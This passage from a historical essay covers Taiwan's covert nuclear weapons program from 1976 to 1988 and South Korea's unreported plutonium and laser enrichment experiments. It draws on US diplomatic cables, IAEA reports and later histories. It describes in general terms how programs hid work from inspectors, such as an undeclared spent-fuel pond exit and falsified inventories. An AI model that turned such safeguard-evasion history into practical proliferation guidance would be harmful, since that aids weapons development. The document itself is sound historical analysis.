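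These pledges, as Burr quotes them, concerned weapons and reprocessing. They did not mention enrichment or heavy water production, both of which later drew complaints.

At a meeting in October, Unger told Chiang that American monitoring would continue. Chiang responded by offering to let American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and "work anywhere in the nuclear field". Unger was wary, partly because their presence might imply that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors. He preferred periodic visits by teams from several American agencies. Resident scientists would have seen far more of INER's daily work than a visiting team. The United States did not take up the offer at the time, so it is hard to judge how sincere Chiang was.

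George H. W. Bush, then the director of the CIA, gave secret testimony that autumn to senators who seemed content with how the administration was handling the problem. One of them, Clifford Case, said "we've ridden the ROC quite hard on this one". (Taiwan's official name is the Republic of China, or ROC.) Unger was less comfortable. The State Department's *ROC Nuclear Intentions* (1976) records his conversation on 18 November with James Shen, Taiwan's ambassador in Washington. Unger mentioned signs that Taiwan was "perhaps not living up completely" to its assurances, though he admitted his information was not very firm. Shen replied that after giving such assurances his government "would be stupid" to try to set up reprocessing facilities.

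### 1977: the fuel pond and the secret agreement

By early January 1977, the State Department had firmer information that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. Kissinger, in his last weeks as secretary of state, ordered another protest. Frederick Chien, Taiwan's vice foreign minister, seemed "bewildered" and promised to look into it.

An American team arrived later that month to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities. It also told its hosts that the United States was becoming stricter about certain kinds of research. INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes" after the presentation. The team concluded that much of the institute's work was more relevant to nuclear explosives than to nuclear power. It was worried about the hot laboratory and about heavy water, which would help Taiwan run more reactors like the TRR. Unger thought the report confirmed INER's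 part in an apparent government decision to acquire the ability to make a nuclear explosive.

Chiang had not helped his case by declaring that Taiwan was capable of building nuclear weapons but did not intend to. When Unger questioned this in March, Chiang agreed through one of his ministers to stop talking about it.

The most damaging discovery was that the pond where used fuel from the TRR cooled had an exit port outside the IAEA's safeguards. Inspectors can't account for fuel unless they know every way it could be removed. A member of the American team learned of the port in Tokyo from an official, most likely an IAEA inspector, whose name the State Department later blacked out. According to Burr's *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (2007), Taiwanese officials apparently tried to conceal the port from the IAEA. The agency's inspectors defended the safeguards and blamed Taiwan's poor cooperation.

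Nobody had found any diversion of fuel, but the port meant that Taiwan could have moved fuel without the inspectors' knowledge, which cast doubt on their earlier accounting. The Carter administration, which had taken office in January, decided that another specific pledge would not be enough and wanted to change the whole direction of Taiwan's nuclear research.

On 26 March the State Department sent Unger a detailed script. Taiwan was to:

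- place all present and future nuclear facilities and materials under its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which allowed only civilian uses;
- end all work on the fuel cycle, and convert any facilities that involved or could lead to weapons-usable material, which ruled out separating plutonium, enriching uranium and developing the ability to produce heavy water;
- transfer all its plutonium to the United States;
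- suspend operation of the TRR;
- avoid any activity that, after consultation with the United States, turned out to have a use in developing nuclear explosives.

The United States also obtained access to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) describes this access as "unlimited" and continuing.

The demand to put everything under the bilateral agreement helped bring Taiwan's facilities under IAEA safeguards without a new agreement between Taiwan and the agency. Charles Van Doren of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had written in December 1972 that the IAEA's board would clearly not approve any new agreements with Taiwan. But an existing arrangement, published in *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (IAEA, 1972), linked the agency's safeguards to the 1955 cooperation agreement between the United States and Taiwan.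 Taiwan could therefore bring facilities under this arrangement by adding them to the bilateral agreement. IAEA officials suggested much the same route to West Germany in 1980, when German firms wanted to supply Taiwanese reactors.

Unger wondered what to say if Chiang asked for evidence of the "serious problems" at INER. Chiang does not seem to have made an issue of it when they met on 28 March. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Chiang repeated his support for President Carter's non-proliferation policy, and Unger left him a formal note setting out the American position. The department had also given the embassy a draft of the reply it wanted.

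Chien then asked what status the exchange of notes would have, and the department answered that it would be a formal agreement between the two governments. On 12 April he delivered Taiwan's acceptance, which the embassy regarded as complete except for a minor point about notifying the IAEA that the TRR had stopped. At the end of the month Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, reported to Carter that Taiwan's government had ordered INER to end its heavy-water reactor project and close the hot laboratory, and Carter wrote "Good" in the margin.

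### How the agreement worked, and where it was vague

By May, Unger believed that Taiwan's leaders were making an "honest, albeit reluctant, effort to comply". They had closed the hot laboratory, suspended the TRR and ended a reprocessing deal with the Dutch firm. That Taiwan still had a deal to end is good evidence that it had not kept its September 1976 promise.

The two governments kept the agreement so secret that most people at INER did not know why their reactor was idle. Their superiors had told them that it was down for routine maintenance, and Cheng wanted to restart the TRR before they became suspicious. Unger had heard rumours of discontent among the nuclear leadership and urged Washington to treat Cheng well, hoping to strengthen the "moderates". The Americans were in no hurry, since they first wanted to be sure that the reactor would be used for purposes they approved of.

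Another American team arrived at the end of May to work out the details. It discussed the spent fuel, stronger IAEA safeguards at the reactor, plutonium disposal and dismantling the hot laboratory. The Taiwanese officials seemed eager to comply, but the embassy warned against complacency because some people would continue to cite Taiwan's fears for its security as an argument for the bomb. A few weeks later the department was already asking Cheng about plutonium processing and the separation of uranium-233, another material that can fuel a bomb.

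In December 1977 Washington set out its terms for restarting the TRR. Taiwan would pay to ship all the reactor's spent fuel to a site chosen by the United States. Until the fuel left, IAEA inspectors would measure it in the pond, watch workers move it to dry storage and seal each storage location. Workers had to move it often enough that the pond never held more than a quarter of the reactor's load, or about fifty fuel elements, which left much less fuel where someone might remove it unseen.

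Taiwan could run the reactor on natural uranium for up to two years. It was then to convert the reactor to fuel enriched to about 20 per cent, if research showed this to be practical. A reactor needs much less of this fuel for the same power, so the reactor would contain much less uranium-238 that could turn into plutonium. If conversion proved impractical, or if circumstances beyond Taiwan's control delayed it, the two governments could agree to let the reactor run on natural uranium for longer.

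American officials also reviewed INER's research program. They understood that the institute had stopped separating americium, a radioactive element, from plutonium. They accepted the rest of the program except for two activities that needed more discussion.

The Americans wanted Taiwan to do no chemical analysis of used fuel until the two governments had agreed on definitions that distinguished it from reprocessing. Scientists may have good reasons to dissolve a small sample and see what is in it, but the work resembles reprocessing on a small scale. Eight months after Brzezinski told Carter that Taiwan had ordered an end to the heavy-water reactor project, INER could still do calculations and conceptual designs for such a reactor, but it could go no further without an agreed framework.

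The rule against anything useful for nuclear explosives was broad, but it relied on consultation, so the United States could not object to work it had not heard about. Scientists could run computer simulations and test conventional explosives without plutonium or a reactor, in places not considered nuclear facilities. American inspectors were best placed to watch the TRR and the laboratories at INER, where they knew what to look for.

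The Institute for Science and International Security concludes that the agreement temporarily forced Taiwan to halt its secret work on weapons. The institute says the text contained ambiguities that Taiwan could interpret for itself, and that the agreement eventually failed on a technical level. It also credits the agreement with creating a strong norm against both nuclear weapons and the means to make them. Both judgements seem fair for the late 1970s. The United States had closed the hot laboratory and gained regular access, which it had not managed with the 1976 pledges. But INER kept its scientists and, once the TRR restarted in 1978, had a source of plutonium.

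Washington may also have had at least one informant inside Taiwan's nuclear program in these years. People have often assumed that this was Chang Hsien-yi, the INER official who defected in 1988. The institute says that he was not an American spy in the 1970s, so one or more other people probably supplied the information.

### 1978: lasers and a categorical denial

After the agreement, in a memorandum that probably dates from March 1978, an official told Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, that the US government still suspected "bomb-related work" in Taiwan. The official said it was unclear whether anyone there intended the work to produce a bomb. By that summer, the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act also allowed the executive branch to suspend nuclear exports to a country that violated IAEA safeguards or its cooperation agreement with the United States.

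When a team returned in July, it looked especially closely at CSIST, the military institute. CSIST's director, General Tang, did not want the visitors there and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons. The released cables are heavily censored, but they suggest that the institute may have been running a secret uranium enrichment program, and that the team could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

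Washington then complained about Taiwan's work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers tuned to affect only one isotope. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance made the complaint in a letter to Chiang, who was by now president. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) contains the full text. Vance wrote that the work had raised "the most serious doubts" about whether the United States could keep exporting nuclear goods to Taiwan, including those for two more power reactors. If anything similar happened again, he would have to consider ending the exports. The threat was serious because Taiwan's power reactors used American fuel.

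Vance, however, told Chiang that the administration had found no deliberate attempt to get around the agreement, and he accepted that there might have been uncertainty about whether the laser work was allowed. Part of the problem was the agreement's third point, which required Taiwan to stop "the development of uranium enrichment and heavy-water-production capabilities". American officials argued that "capabilities" covered research as well as production. They conceded that some laser work might fall in a "grey area" but said that all of it had to stop because any of it could contribute to enrichment. The United States was in effect settling the meaning of the agreement after it had found the work, which makes the laser research a weaker example of a broken promise than the Dutch deal.

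The talking points that accompanied the letter contained another complaint, that INER had been slow to convert some of its facilities, although its research seemed to comply with the agreement. After fifteen months it still had not converted a laboratory designed to produce plutonium metal, the form needed for the core of a bomb. It had also done little to redirect its research towards nuclear power.

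The United States asked Chiang to promise that no one would work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production at INER, CSIST or anywhere else, in Taiwan or abroad. It also told him to make sure all his scientists knew about the nuclear agreements and obeyed them. This request was awkward because the central agreement was secret, and the year before, most of INER's staff had believed a cover story about it.

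Unger delivered the letter in early September and found Chiang "more obviously annoyed and disturbed" than at any of their earlier meetings. Chiang told him that Washington "should take the President's word". He complained that because Taiwan was vulnerable and had a "unique relationship" with the United States, the Americans could treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He refused to discuss the letter or the talking points and insisted that Unger take nuclear matters to the foreign ministry from then on.

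Chiang still answered within a week. He assured Vance that his government "has no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear ...". He said it was not doing research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and that the work at CSIST had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. He also repeated his invitation to American scientists, proposing that they work with Taiwanese colleagues over the long term to prevent "misunderstandings". Unger now considered this a useful idea. The Americans had asked about future work, but the denial of research that Burr quotes is in the present tense. Officials have blacked out parts of the cable containing the reply, so Chiang may have promised more there.

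State Department intelligence officials called the reply "highly reassuring". In a briefing prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed the exports, they wrote that there was no evidence of a weapons development program, though some of INER's projects still needed "close scrutiny". But the US embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open", according to State Department records. Both assessments could be right if Taiwan was hedging.

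Throughout these exchanges, Washington was preparing to break formal relations with Taiwan and end the treaty committing it to defend the island. In September 1977 Vance told Taiwan's ambassador that the ultimate American goal was full normalisation with Beijing, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Unger had warned earlier that year that Taiwan's nuclear decisions would probably depend on how secure it felt. On 15 December 1978, three months after Chiang's letter to Vance, Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing. Under the timetable in the Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), American forces would leave Taiwan by the end of April 1979 and the defence treaty would end by 1 January 1980.

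The United States wanted Taiwan's nuclear promises to outlast the treaty. A week after Carter's announcement, State Department officials were working on a revised nuclear agreement that included a confidential assurance from Taiwan that it would consider itself bound by the NPT and by the secret understandings of 1976 to 1978.

The inspections continued too. An American team that visited in May 1979 found INER's staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw no research in the grey area. Much of the discussion was about converting the TRR to enriched fuel. In July 1980, around the time the two-year limit on natural uranium was due to run out, the Carter administration had only just put together a proposal for starting the conversion.

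## How was Taiwan's program closed in 1988?

In December 1987, American and Taiwanese officials were still discussing how to convert the TRR to enriched fuel, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), which lists declassified State Department papers with their dates. The reactor kept making plutonium during these talks.

In June 1982 Taiwan agreed to send all the TRR's used fuel to the United States, but the work went slowly. *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, a State Department memorandum (Negroponte 1986), put the number of rods in storage at about 2,000, with the reactor discharging another 180 a year. The stored rods were about eleven years' worth of fuel and, at seven to ten kilograms of plutonium a year, would have contained roughly 75 to 110 kilograms, enough for a dozen bombs or more if Taiwan could separate it.

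Money was part of the difficulty, because moving all the fuel would cost around $100 million and the two sides had agreed how to share the costs only for the Canadian-origin rods, about a fifth of the total. Negroponte was otherwise content, writing that safeguards were "adequate" and that the wider nuclear talks with Taiwan were "very upbeat". He wrote this the year after Taiwan's most powerful general had ordered INER to get ready to build a bomb.

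### Hau's order

The general was Hau Pei-tsun, chief of the general staff for most of the 1980s. In 1985 he told INER to reach the point where it could produce nuclear weapons within three to six months. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 2018 history by David Albright and Andrea Stricker for the Institute for Science and International Security and the fullest account, traces that timeline to the military's belief that Taiwan could hold out for no more than three to six months after a Chinese attack began. On that schedule, Taiwan could wait until a war started and still hope to build a bomb before it lost.

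Taiwan's program was an advanced form of nuclear hedging. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), which draws on the declassified cables, estimates that the last steps to a bomb would have taken a few months, presumably too little time for Beijing or Washington to intervene.

Taiwan decided early on not to carry out a full-scale nuclear test because the island was too small for an underground explosion and one at sea would have been politically impossible. Its weapon designers relied instead on computer simulations, eventually run on supercomputers, and on experiments with high explosives. They also ran "cold" tests, which try out a weapon's components without a nuclear explosion. Hau confirmed the simulations in January 2000, telling reporters that CSIST researchers had used data they had acquired on nuclear explosions, the Taipei Times reported.

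The designers planned an oval core to help make the bomb small enough to fit in a fighter's external fuel tank. The aircraft was to be the Indigenous Defense Fighter, which Taiwan was then developing. Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director at the time, later explained this choice in an oral history. *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* (Lo and Chung, 2017), a newspaper report on the book, quotes him as saying that Taiwan could adjust the range of its own aircraft without consulting anyone. With the bomb on board, the fighter would have flown about 800 kilometres, far enough to reach Shanghai but not Beijing, and CSIST hoped to extend this to 1,000. The pilot was to be unmarried. He would be told only that he would probably not come back, and would not know what the aircraft was carrying.

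The United States had stopped Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon to China, but Albright and Stricker write that it inadvertently helped with the fighter. They also found little sign that Taiwan had a strategy for using the bomb. Its leaders seem to have believed that announcing they had one would be enough to deter an attack.

### A hot cell or a large plant?

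Taiwan still had to separate the plutonium, but it had closed INER's hot laboratory in 1977. It bought equipment and expertise piece by piece, mainly from European suppliers, and in the 1980s it began building a new facility in secret. This violated the 1977 agreement with Washington.

The sources disagree about what Taiwan was building. Albright and Stricker call it a "relatively large plutonium separation plant". Tung Chao-chin's history *台灣核彈* ("Taiwan's Nuclear Bomb", 2026) describes a new hot cell in CSIST's outer compound. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since the core of any reprocessing plant is a hot cell or a row of them. But a single small cell, unlike a plant, could not have supplied a weapons program.

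Taiwan made the facility unusable by filling it with concrete, which according to Albright and Stricker took 50 trucks and most of the island's production for the day. The amount of concrete gives a rough idea of the facility's size. A mixer truck typically carries about seven cubic metres, so 50 trucks making one trip each would have delivered around 350 cubic metres, enough to fill a cube seven metres on a side. That suggests one very large hot cell or a few smaller ones. But 50 truckloads could hardly have been most of a day's concrete for an industrial island of 20 million people. Either the trucks made many trips, in which case the building was much bigger, or someone exaggerated the story.

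### How close was the bomb?

Several people close to the program say it had nearly succeeded. Hau claimed in 2000 that Taiwan had acquired the ability to make nuclear weapons long before, and compared its position to Israel's. *核彈MIT*, a Thinking Taiwan article about a book by project scientist David Ho, also says the program came close to completion. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, a 2025 CNN report by Cheung, attributes the same view to proliferation experts.

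These claims are plausible for the weapon's design, although without a test nobody could be sure it would work. They are harder to accept for the program as a whole, because Taiwan was still building the separation plant when the Americans intervened, and the fighter did not fly until 1989. Hau also had a personal interest, since he made his claim while launching his diaries and reminding reporters what he had done for the armed forces. In January 1988 Taiwan probably could not have met his deadline of three to six months.

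Taiwan could have come much closer to a bomb once the plant was running. It already had the used fuel, although the IAEA had put extra cameras at the reactor in the 1970s and might well have noticed if Taiwan took any. American officials therefore had good reason to act before Taiwan finished the plant, even if a bomb was not imminent.

### How Chang came to work for the CIA

Chang joined the weapons program in 1967 as an army captain. The government sent him to train at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He told Cheung that the students who went to the United States all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons work. He finished a doctorate in nuclear engineering in 1976, returned to Taiwan the next year, and led the development of INER's computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions.

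Chang's accounts of his recruitment don't quite match. He told Cheung that a man claiming to work for a company interested in nuclear power had phoned him in 1969 or 1970 and invited him to lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA. The agency approached him again in 1980, during a trip to the United States. He agreed to talk, passed a lie-detector test, did occasional tasks and became a regular informant in 1984. The oral history, as Lo and Chung report it, dates the contact to 1982. Albright and Stricker, whose book draws on long interviews with Chang, rule out the 1970s.

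The 1980 and 1984 dates could both be right if one refers to the first conversation and the other to regular work. The 1982 date may be a slip of memory or a reporter's mistake. All of these accounts rely largely on Chang's memories decades later, but in each he was in contact with the CIA before Hau gave his order in 1985.

For four years Chang met a case officer he knew as "Mark" every few months in safe houses around Taipei, including a flat near the Shilin night market. Mark asked him to confirm intelligence from other sources, describe INER's recent projects and photograph sensitive documents. According to the oral history, they talked mostly about what the government was buying for its weapons research and what officials had said at meetings. The purchases were useful to know about because so much of the equipment came from abroad.

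Albright calls Chang the most crucial informant in the case. American officials had suspected Taiwan for years, but every piece of work had a civilian explanation that they could not disprove. Albright told Cheung that Chang gave them "heavy evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny".

Tung doubts that Chang, INER's deputy director, had told the Americans so much. Tung asks why, if Chang was reporting to the CIA, the State Department kept accepting INER's explanations when it reviewed export licences, and why nobody objected while the new hot cell was built in plain view. INER staff recalled that the American inspectors looked surprised when they saw it in January 1988. Tung concludes that Chang had no part in the core work, that some of his information was wrong, and that the Americans learned about the building only when they questioned him after his escape.

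The inspectors' surprise is weak evidence, since it depends on how their hosts judged their reactions, and the inspectors may not have known everything the CIA knew. The agency could also have kept quiet about the building to protect its source, and the officials who handled export licences may never have heard of him. But Tung's argument makes it less certain that Washington knew the full extent of the program before Chang left.

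### Why the Americans took him out

In October 1987 Chang, who handled arrangements with the Americans for shipping used fuel, wanted to visit the United States. INER's director thought the trip unnecessary and refused. American officials then intervened formally, and Chang went. Tung infers that the CIA used the visit to arrange Chang's departure three months later.

According to The Diplomat, American officials believed that Chang's information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to trace it to him, and that a prosecution would embarrass both governments. Tung objects that Taiwan's security services had shown no sign of suspecting Chang. But they would have started looking for the source once Washington confronted Taiwan with details that only a few people at INER knew.

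The CIA gave Chang a work visa, a new passport and a cover story through a US-registered company. He left around 9 January 1988, flying from Kaohsiung in southern Taiwan to Seattle via Hong Kong. His wife travelled through Japan and met him in the United States.

Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January, about four days after Chang left. Cheung writes that the Reagan administration used Chiang's death as an opportunity. That may be true of the confrontation that followed, but it cannot explain why the CIA took Chang out when it did. Albright and Stricker date the American decision to 1987, when officials could already see that Chiang was dying. Taiwan was also moving from martial law towards elections, and the administration feared that Hau would use the uncertainty to take control of the government and order the production of nuclear weapons.

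Vice President Lee Teng-hui, an agricultural economist with no following in the army, became president. Nobody knew whether he could control Hau, who remained chief of the general staff.

Tung explains the timing differently, suggesting that Washington expected Chang's defection to shock Chiang into dismissing Hau, and that Chiang's death prevented this. Tung infers this from events, without supporting documents. The theory also fits poorly with what came next, since the Americans concentrated on closing facilities and Hau kept his post. Still, Tung agrees with Albright and Stricker that Hau was the Americans' main worry.

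Hau never attempted a coup, and in 1990 Lee made him premier. But the fear of a coup may still have been reasonable. Hau had set up the program so that a leader could order a bomb and have one within months, which made it much more important who led Taiwan.

The State Department seems to have carried on much of its ordinary business with Taiwan until the last moment. The National Archives list includes a draft agreement, dated 7 January, on the next phase of fuel shipments. Chang left two days later. The officials involved either did not know what was coming or were acting as if nothing had changed.

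### The demands and the dismantling

On 17 January, David Dean, who represented the United States in its unofficial relations with Taiwan, brought Lee a memorandum drafted by the State Department. Tung writes that both sides understood that the Americans had Chang, though the memorandum did not say so. Washington wanted Taiwan to renounce nuclear weapons in writing, close the TRR, give up the reactor's heavy water and used fuel, and dismantle the separation plant.

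A large team of American nuclear experts arrived two days later and told INER to shut down the reactor at once. INER had just finished overhauling the reactor and had notified the IAEA only days earlier that it was restarting it. When the agency heard of the sudden shutdown, it sent an urgent message to Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council asking whether there had been an accident. According to Tung, the council, which was responsible for nuclear safety, was just as confused.

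The Americans dealt with Taiwan directly and kept the dispute out of international bodies. The Diplomat explains that the State Department wanted to spare Taiwan public embarrassment and a private confession. The affair stayed secret for about two months. In mid-March Defence Minister Cheng Wei-yuan disclosed a warrant for Chang's arrest, and Taipei newspapers speculated that he had fled to the United States with confidential blueprints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Ten days later the Los Angeles Times summarized a New York Times report that named Chang as the informant and said that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant.

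The physical work took longer than the diplomacy, and the fuel took longest. Most of the dates below come from the titles of declassified papers, which show when officials were working on each matter but not always when they finished.

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Shutting down the TRR | Around 19 January 1988. Papers on decommissioning it date from March. |
| Stopping work on the separation plant | By late March 1988. Taiwan later filled the plant with concrete. |
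| Sending the heavy water to the United States | Papers on the shipment run from 20 May to 20 June 1988. |
| Checking CSIST and reorganising the Atomic Energy Council | October 1988. |
| Removing most of the used fuel | A few years, under a project the two sides had agreed in 1982. |

Removing the heavy water made the shutdown harder to reverse, because a reactor of the TRR's type cannot run without it. The concrete made the separation plant harder to reopen. The used fuel already contained plutonium, so it would have been the greatest danger if Taiwan had restarted the program. Fortunately, the Americans had spent years preparing to move the fuel.

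Taiwan also accepted a new rule that barred military programs from doing nuclear research and nuclear programs from doing classified military research. The rule applied to whole institutions, whereas the 1977 agreement had restricted particular activities.

Albright and Stricker estimate that the basic steps of closing the program took less than a year. According to The Diplomat, the United States no longer had significant concerns about Taiwan's nuclear work by late 1988.

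### Was Chang a traitor?

Chang, now in his eighties and living in Idaho, still defends what he did. "There is no betrayal at all," he told Cheung in 2025, though later in the interview he qualified this with "at least not to myself". He said he had believed Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, who warned that Beijing would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident had also strengthened his conviction that someone had to stop the program.

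Chang has emphasised other reasons in the past. According to the Taipei Times, he told reporters in 2017 that he had feared "ambitious politicians", including military strongmen, might use the weapons. His 1988 resignation letter named the Democratic Progressive Party, then a new opposition party, as one of five reasons for leaving. When reporters asked about this, he said it surprised him too, because he had not been worried about that party. Tung suggests less noble motives, including resentment of INER's director and the difficulty of refusing the CIA once it had recruited him. Chang may have had all of these reasons, but he later put more weight on preventing a war than he seems to have done in the letter.

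His critics say he had no right to make the choice for Taiwan. Chang Jung-feng, who served on Lee's national security team, said the defection was a betrayal and had deprived the armed forces of a deterrent, according to the Taipei Times. Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies at Tamkang University, calls him a traitor. Huang told Cheung that nuclear weapons would have been a useful bargaining tool with Beijing.

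Albright and Stricker consider Chang a patriot who risked his life, and want Taiwan's government to reconsider its treatment of him. Albright argues that a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely. He adds that the United States might have reduced its military aid or its commitment to Taiwan once it found out about the bomb.

Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, disputes that Chang's disclosures prevented an invasion, arguing that China could not have invaded Taiwan in 1987 and was on cordial terms with Washington. He also thinks Albright and Stricker ignore how much has changed since then. Taiwan became a democracy, China became far stronger, and American protection began to look less certain. In his view, Washington might have brought the program under responsible control instead of ending it.

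Ordeman is probably right about an invasion, but China could have bombarded or blockaded the island without landing an army. His alternative would also have required the United States to tolerate a Taiwanese bomb for decades, after opposing one since the 1970s. Su Tzu-yun of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research told Cheung that precision missiles can now do much of what the military once wanted tactical nuclear weapons for, such as destroying a landing force.

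Nobody can show that Chang prevented a war, because nobody knows how China would have responded to a Taiwanese bomb. There is much better evidence that he helped the United States close the program before Taiwan had a working separation plant. The warrant for his arrest expired in July 2000, but he has never returned to Taiwan. He told Cheung that he was unsure how people there would receive him.

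## Did secret work continue after the promises?

Some of the weapons work continued after the promises, including at a secret plant in Taiwan in the 1980s. This does not fit the usual account, given in an article in the CIA's journal, that the United States learned of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs early and took "quick and effective action to shut them down".

A government under pressure may stop the work, dismissing staff and dismantling equipment. It may scale the work back and, as a hedge, keep the skills and equipment under a civilian or conventional military label. Or it may continue the work and hide it better, with undeclared material, concealed buildings or false records. Outsiders can easily mistake hidden work for work that has stopped, so what inspectors found decades later is often better evidence than what American officials believed at the time.

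### South Korea in 1978

In June 1978, eighteen months after Park suspended Project 890, the CIA reviewed what was left of it. Its report, which Hayes and Moon quote at length, found no evidence of current weapons design, weapons fabrication or stockpiling of bomb material, and no sign that South Korea was trying to acquire reprocessing or enrichment. ADD had moved its nuclear designers to high explosives and its chemical weapons team to non-offensive research.

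But missile work had resumed in September 1977, and ADD began test flights of its modified Nike-Hercules the following April. The CIA thought the engineers wanted to show Park, or at least give him the impression, that they could build a long-range missile, so that he would approve one with a range of 300 to 500 kilometres. The test site reportedly had a cover name, the Anhung Meteorological Observation Center.

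If South Korea had already promised to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres, these plans conflicted with that promise. Hayes and Moon date the promise to 1975 or 1976, but Han writes in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* that the US and South Korean governments agreed on the limit only after a successful missile test in September 1978.

The explosives research could have been for conventional arms, but South Korea had bought some of the special instruments used to test implosion designs, and the CIA was not sure where they were. South Korea had also bought lasers that suggested "the beginning of a limited laser isotope separation (LIS) program". It showed no interest in the enrichment methods that commercial fuel suppliers used, which made a weapons motive more plausible. The signs of a laser program are hard to reconcile with the CIA's finding that nobody was seeking an enrichment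 capability. The analysts may have thought the laser work too preliminary to count.

Nuclear researchers believed they could defer to American preferences and still do enough to keep the option of a bomb open. Some leaders disliked this work, but the government tolerated it because it involved no commitment to build one. The CIA could see much of this hedging, and thought the research institutes had been "only marginally successful" since late 1976 in getting approval for what they wanted to do.

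In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that President Carter's plan to withdraw American troops may have made South Korea pursue nuclear weapons more secretly. His best evidence is that Park reportedly told his senior economic adviser in November 1976, the month Carter was elected, to develop a full nuclear industry "without making much noise". The next month the government founded the Korean Nuclear Fuel Development Institute. In 1977, at American insistence, the government ordered the institute to test used fuel rods but not to reprocess them.

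Han reports suspicions that the institute was researching reprocessing and enrichment anyway, but concludes that American and IAEA monitoring kept it from achieving anything meaningful. Lanoszka is also cautious and discusses only what would follow "if" South Korea did nuclear work in the late 1970s. Park's instruction could have referred to an ordinary civilian industry that he expected Washington to dislike. From May 1977, officials also discussed a nuclear option in public speeches, which the CIA saw partly as an attempt to make Carter reconsider.

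### Chun's closures

Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power in a coup after Park's assassination, went much further than Park had. According to Han, Chun's government closed KAERI in September 1980, and three months later the science ministry renamed it the Korea Advanced Energy Research Institute, dropping the word "Atomic" for almost nine years. Many nuclear scientists lost their jobs. In 1981 the government also dismissed a third of ADD's missile staff. Chun later told his successor, Roh Tae-woo, that he had ended the nuclear and missile programs by laying people off and breaking up the organisations.

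Chun had taken power by force and wanted American support for his government. Hayes and Moon describe him as desperate for recognition from the Reagan administration.

Dismissing experts is better evidence of stopping than a promise, because a government cannot quickly replace them. But Han is wrong that the renamed institute avoided all research on the fuel cycle. In July 1981, about seven months after the name change, the institute put a small uranium assembly into a research reactor in Seoul. The next spring its scientists dissolved the assembly to separate the plutonium.

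### The experiments South Korea did not report

The outside world learned of this only in 2004. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*, the IAEA's report to its governing board that November, describes several experiments that South Korea should have declared.

The assembly had five fuel pins and about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, which is mostly uranium-238. It spent 82 days in the reactor. In April and May 1982 scientists dissolved it in a hot cell and used PUREX, the standard chemical process for reprocessing. South Korea estimated that the assembly had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium and that less than 40 milligrams ended up in the solution it kept. Even 0.7 grams is less than one eight-thousandth of what a bomb needs. The plutonium was about 98 per cent plutonium-239, which would have suited a weapon.

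South Korea's records are more incriminating than the quantity of material involved. It had properly told the agency about moving the assembly to the reactor. But its inventory of 31 May 1982 listed the assembly as still in the reactor core, although scientists had already dissolved it. In September 1983, South Korea wrote it off as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated.

The laser experiments came much later, in early 2000, when KAERI scientists vaporised natural uranium and used lasers to separate out uranium-235. From 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal they produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, which averaged 10.2 per cent uranium-235 and peaked at 77 per cent. A bomb would take roughly a hundred thousand times as much. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the equipment was originally meant to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a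 metal that absorbs neutrons. But KAERI had done at least ten related experiments with uranium since 1993, so the uranium work was not a sudden diversion.

South Korea had also tried to enrich uranium chemically between 1979 and 1981. It aimed for 3 per cent uranium-235, a level suitable for power reactors, but reached 0.72 per cent, barely above the level in natural uranium. In the 1980s it secretly made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal, some of which it used in the laser experiments.

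The International Atomic Energy Agency took years to establish that South Korea had secretly separated plutonium. In November 1997, inspectors took samples from the hot cells in Seoul and found two particles containing plutonium that no declared activity could explain. The sampling technique was fairly new, so they treated the result cautiously. They raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. After more samples gave the same result in 2003, it admitted in March 2004 that it had separated plutonium in an experiment 22 years earlier.

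South Korea also turned down the agency's requests to visit its laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It disclosed the enrichment in August 2004, after bringing into force an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and requires fuller declarations.

The government said scientists had done all of this without its knowledge. That may be true of the laser work, which it said only KAERI's president had approved. But KAERI was a state institute, and someone gave the IAEA false records in the 1980s. South Korea also insisted until 2004 that its laser research involved no nuclear material. Either the government misled the inspectors or it repeated KAERI's claims without checking them.

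IAEA staff apparently disagreed about whether the experiments meant South Korea had never given up its weapons program, according to a source inside the agency cited in Stratfor's *South Korea's Nuclear Experiments* (2004). Lanoszka uses the violations of the early 1980s to argue that nuclear misbehaviour did not necessarily end with Park. Those violations do show that some scientists kept working on both routes to bomb material. But the agency reported no connection to warhead design, and its preliminary view was that the Seoul site had separated plutonium only once. A hidden weapons program would probably have repeated the experiment and tried to scale it up.

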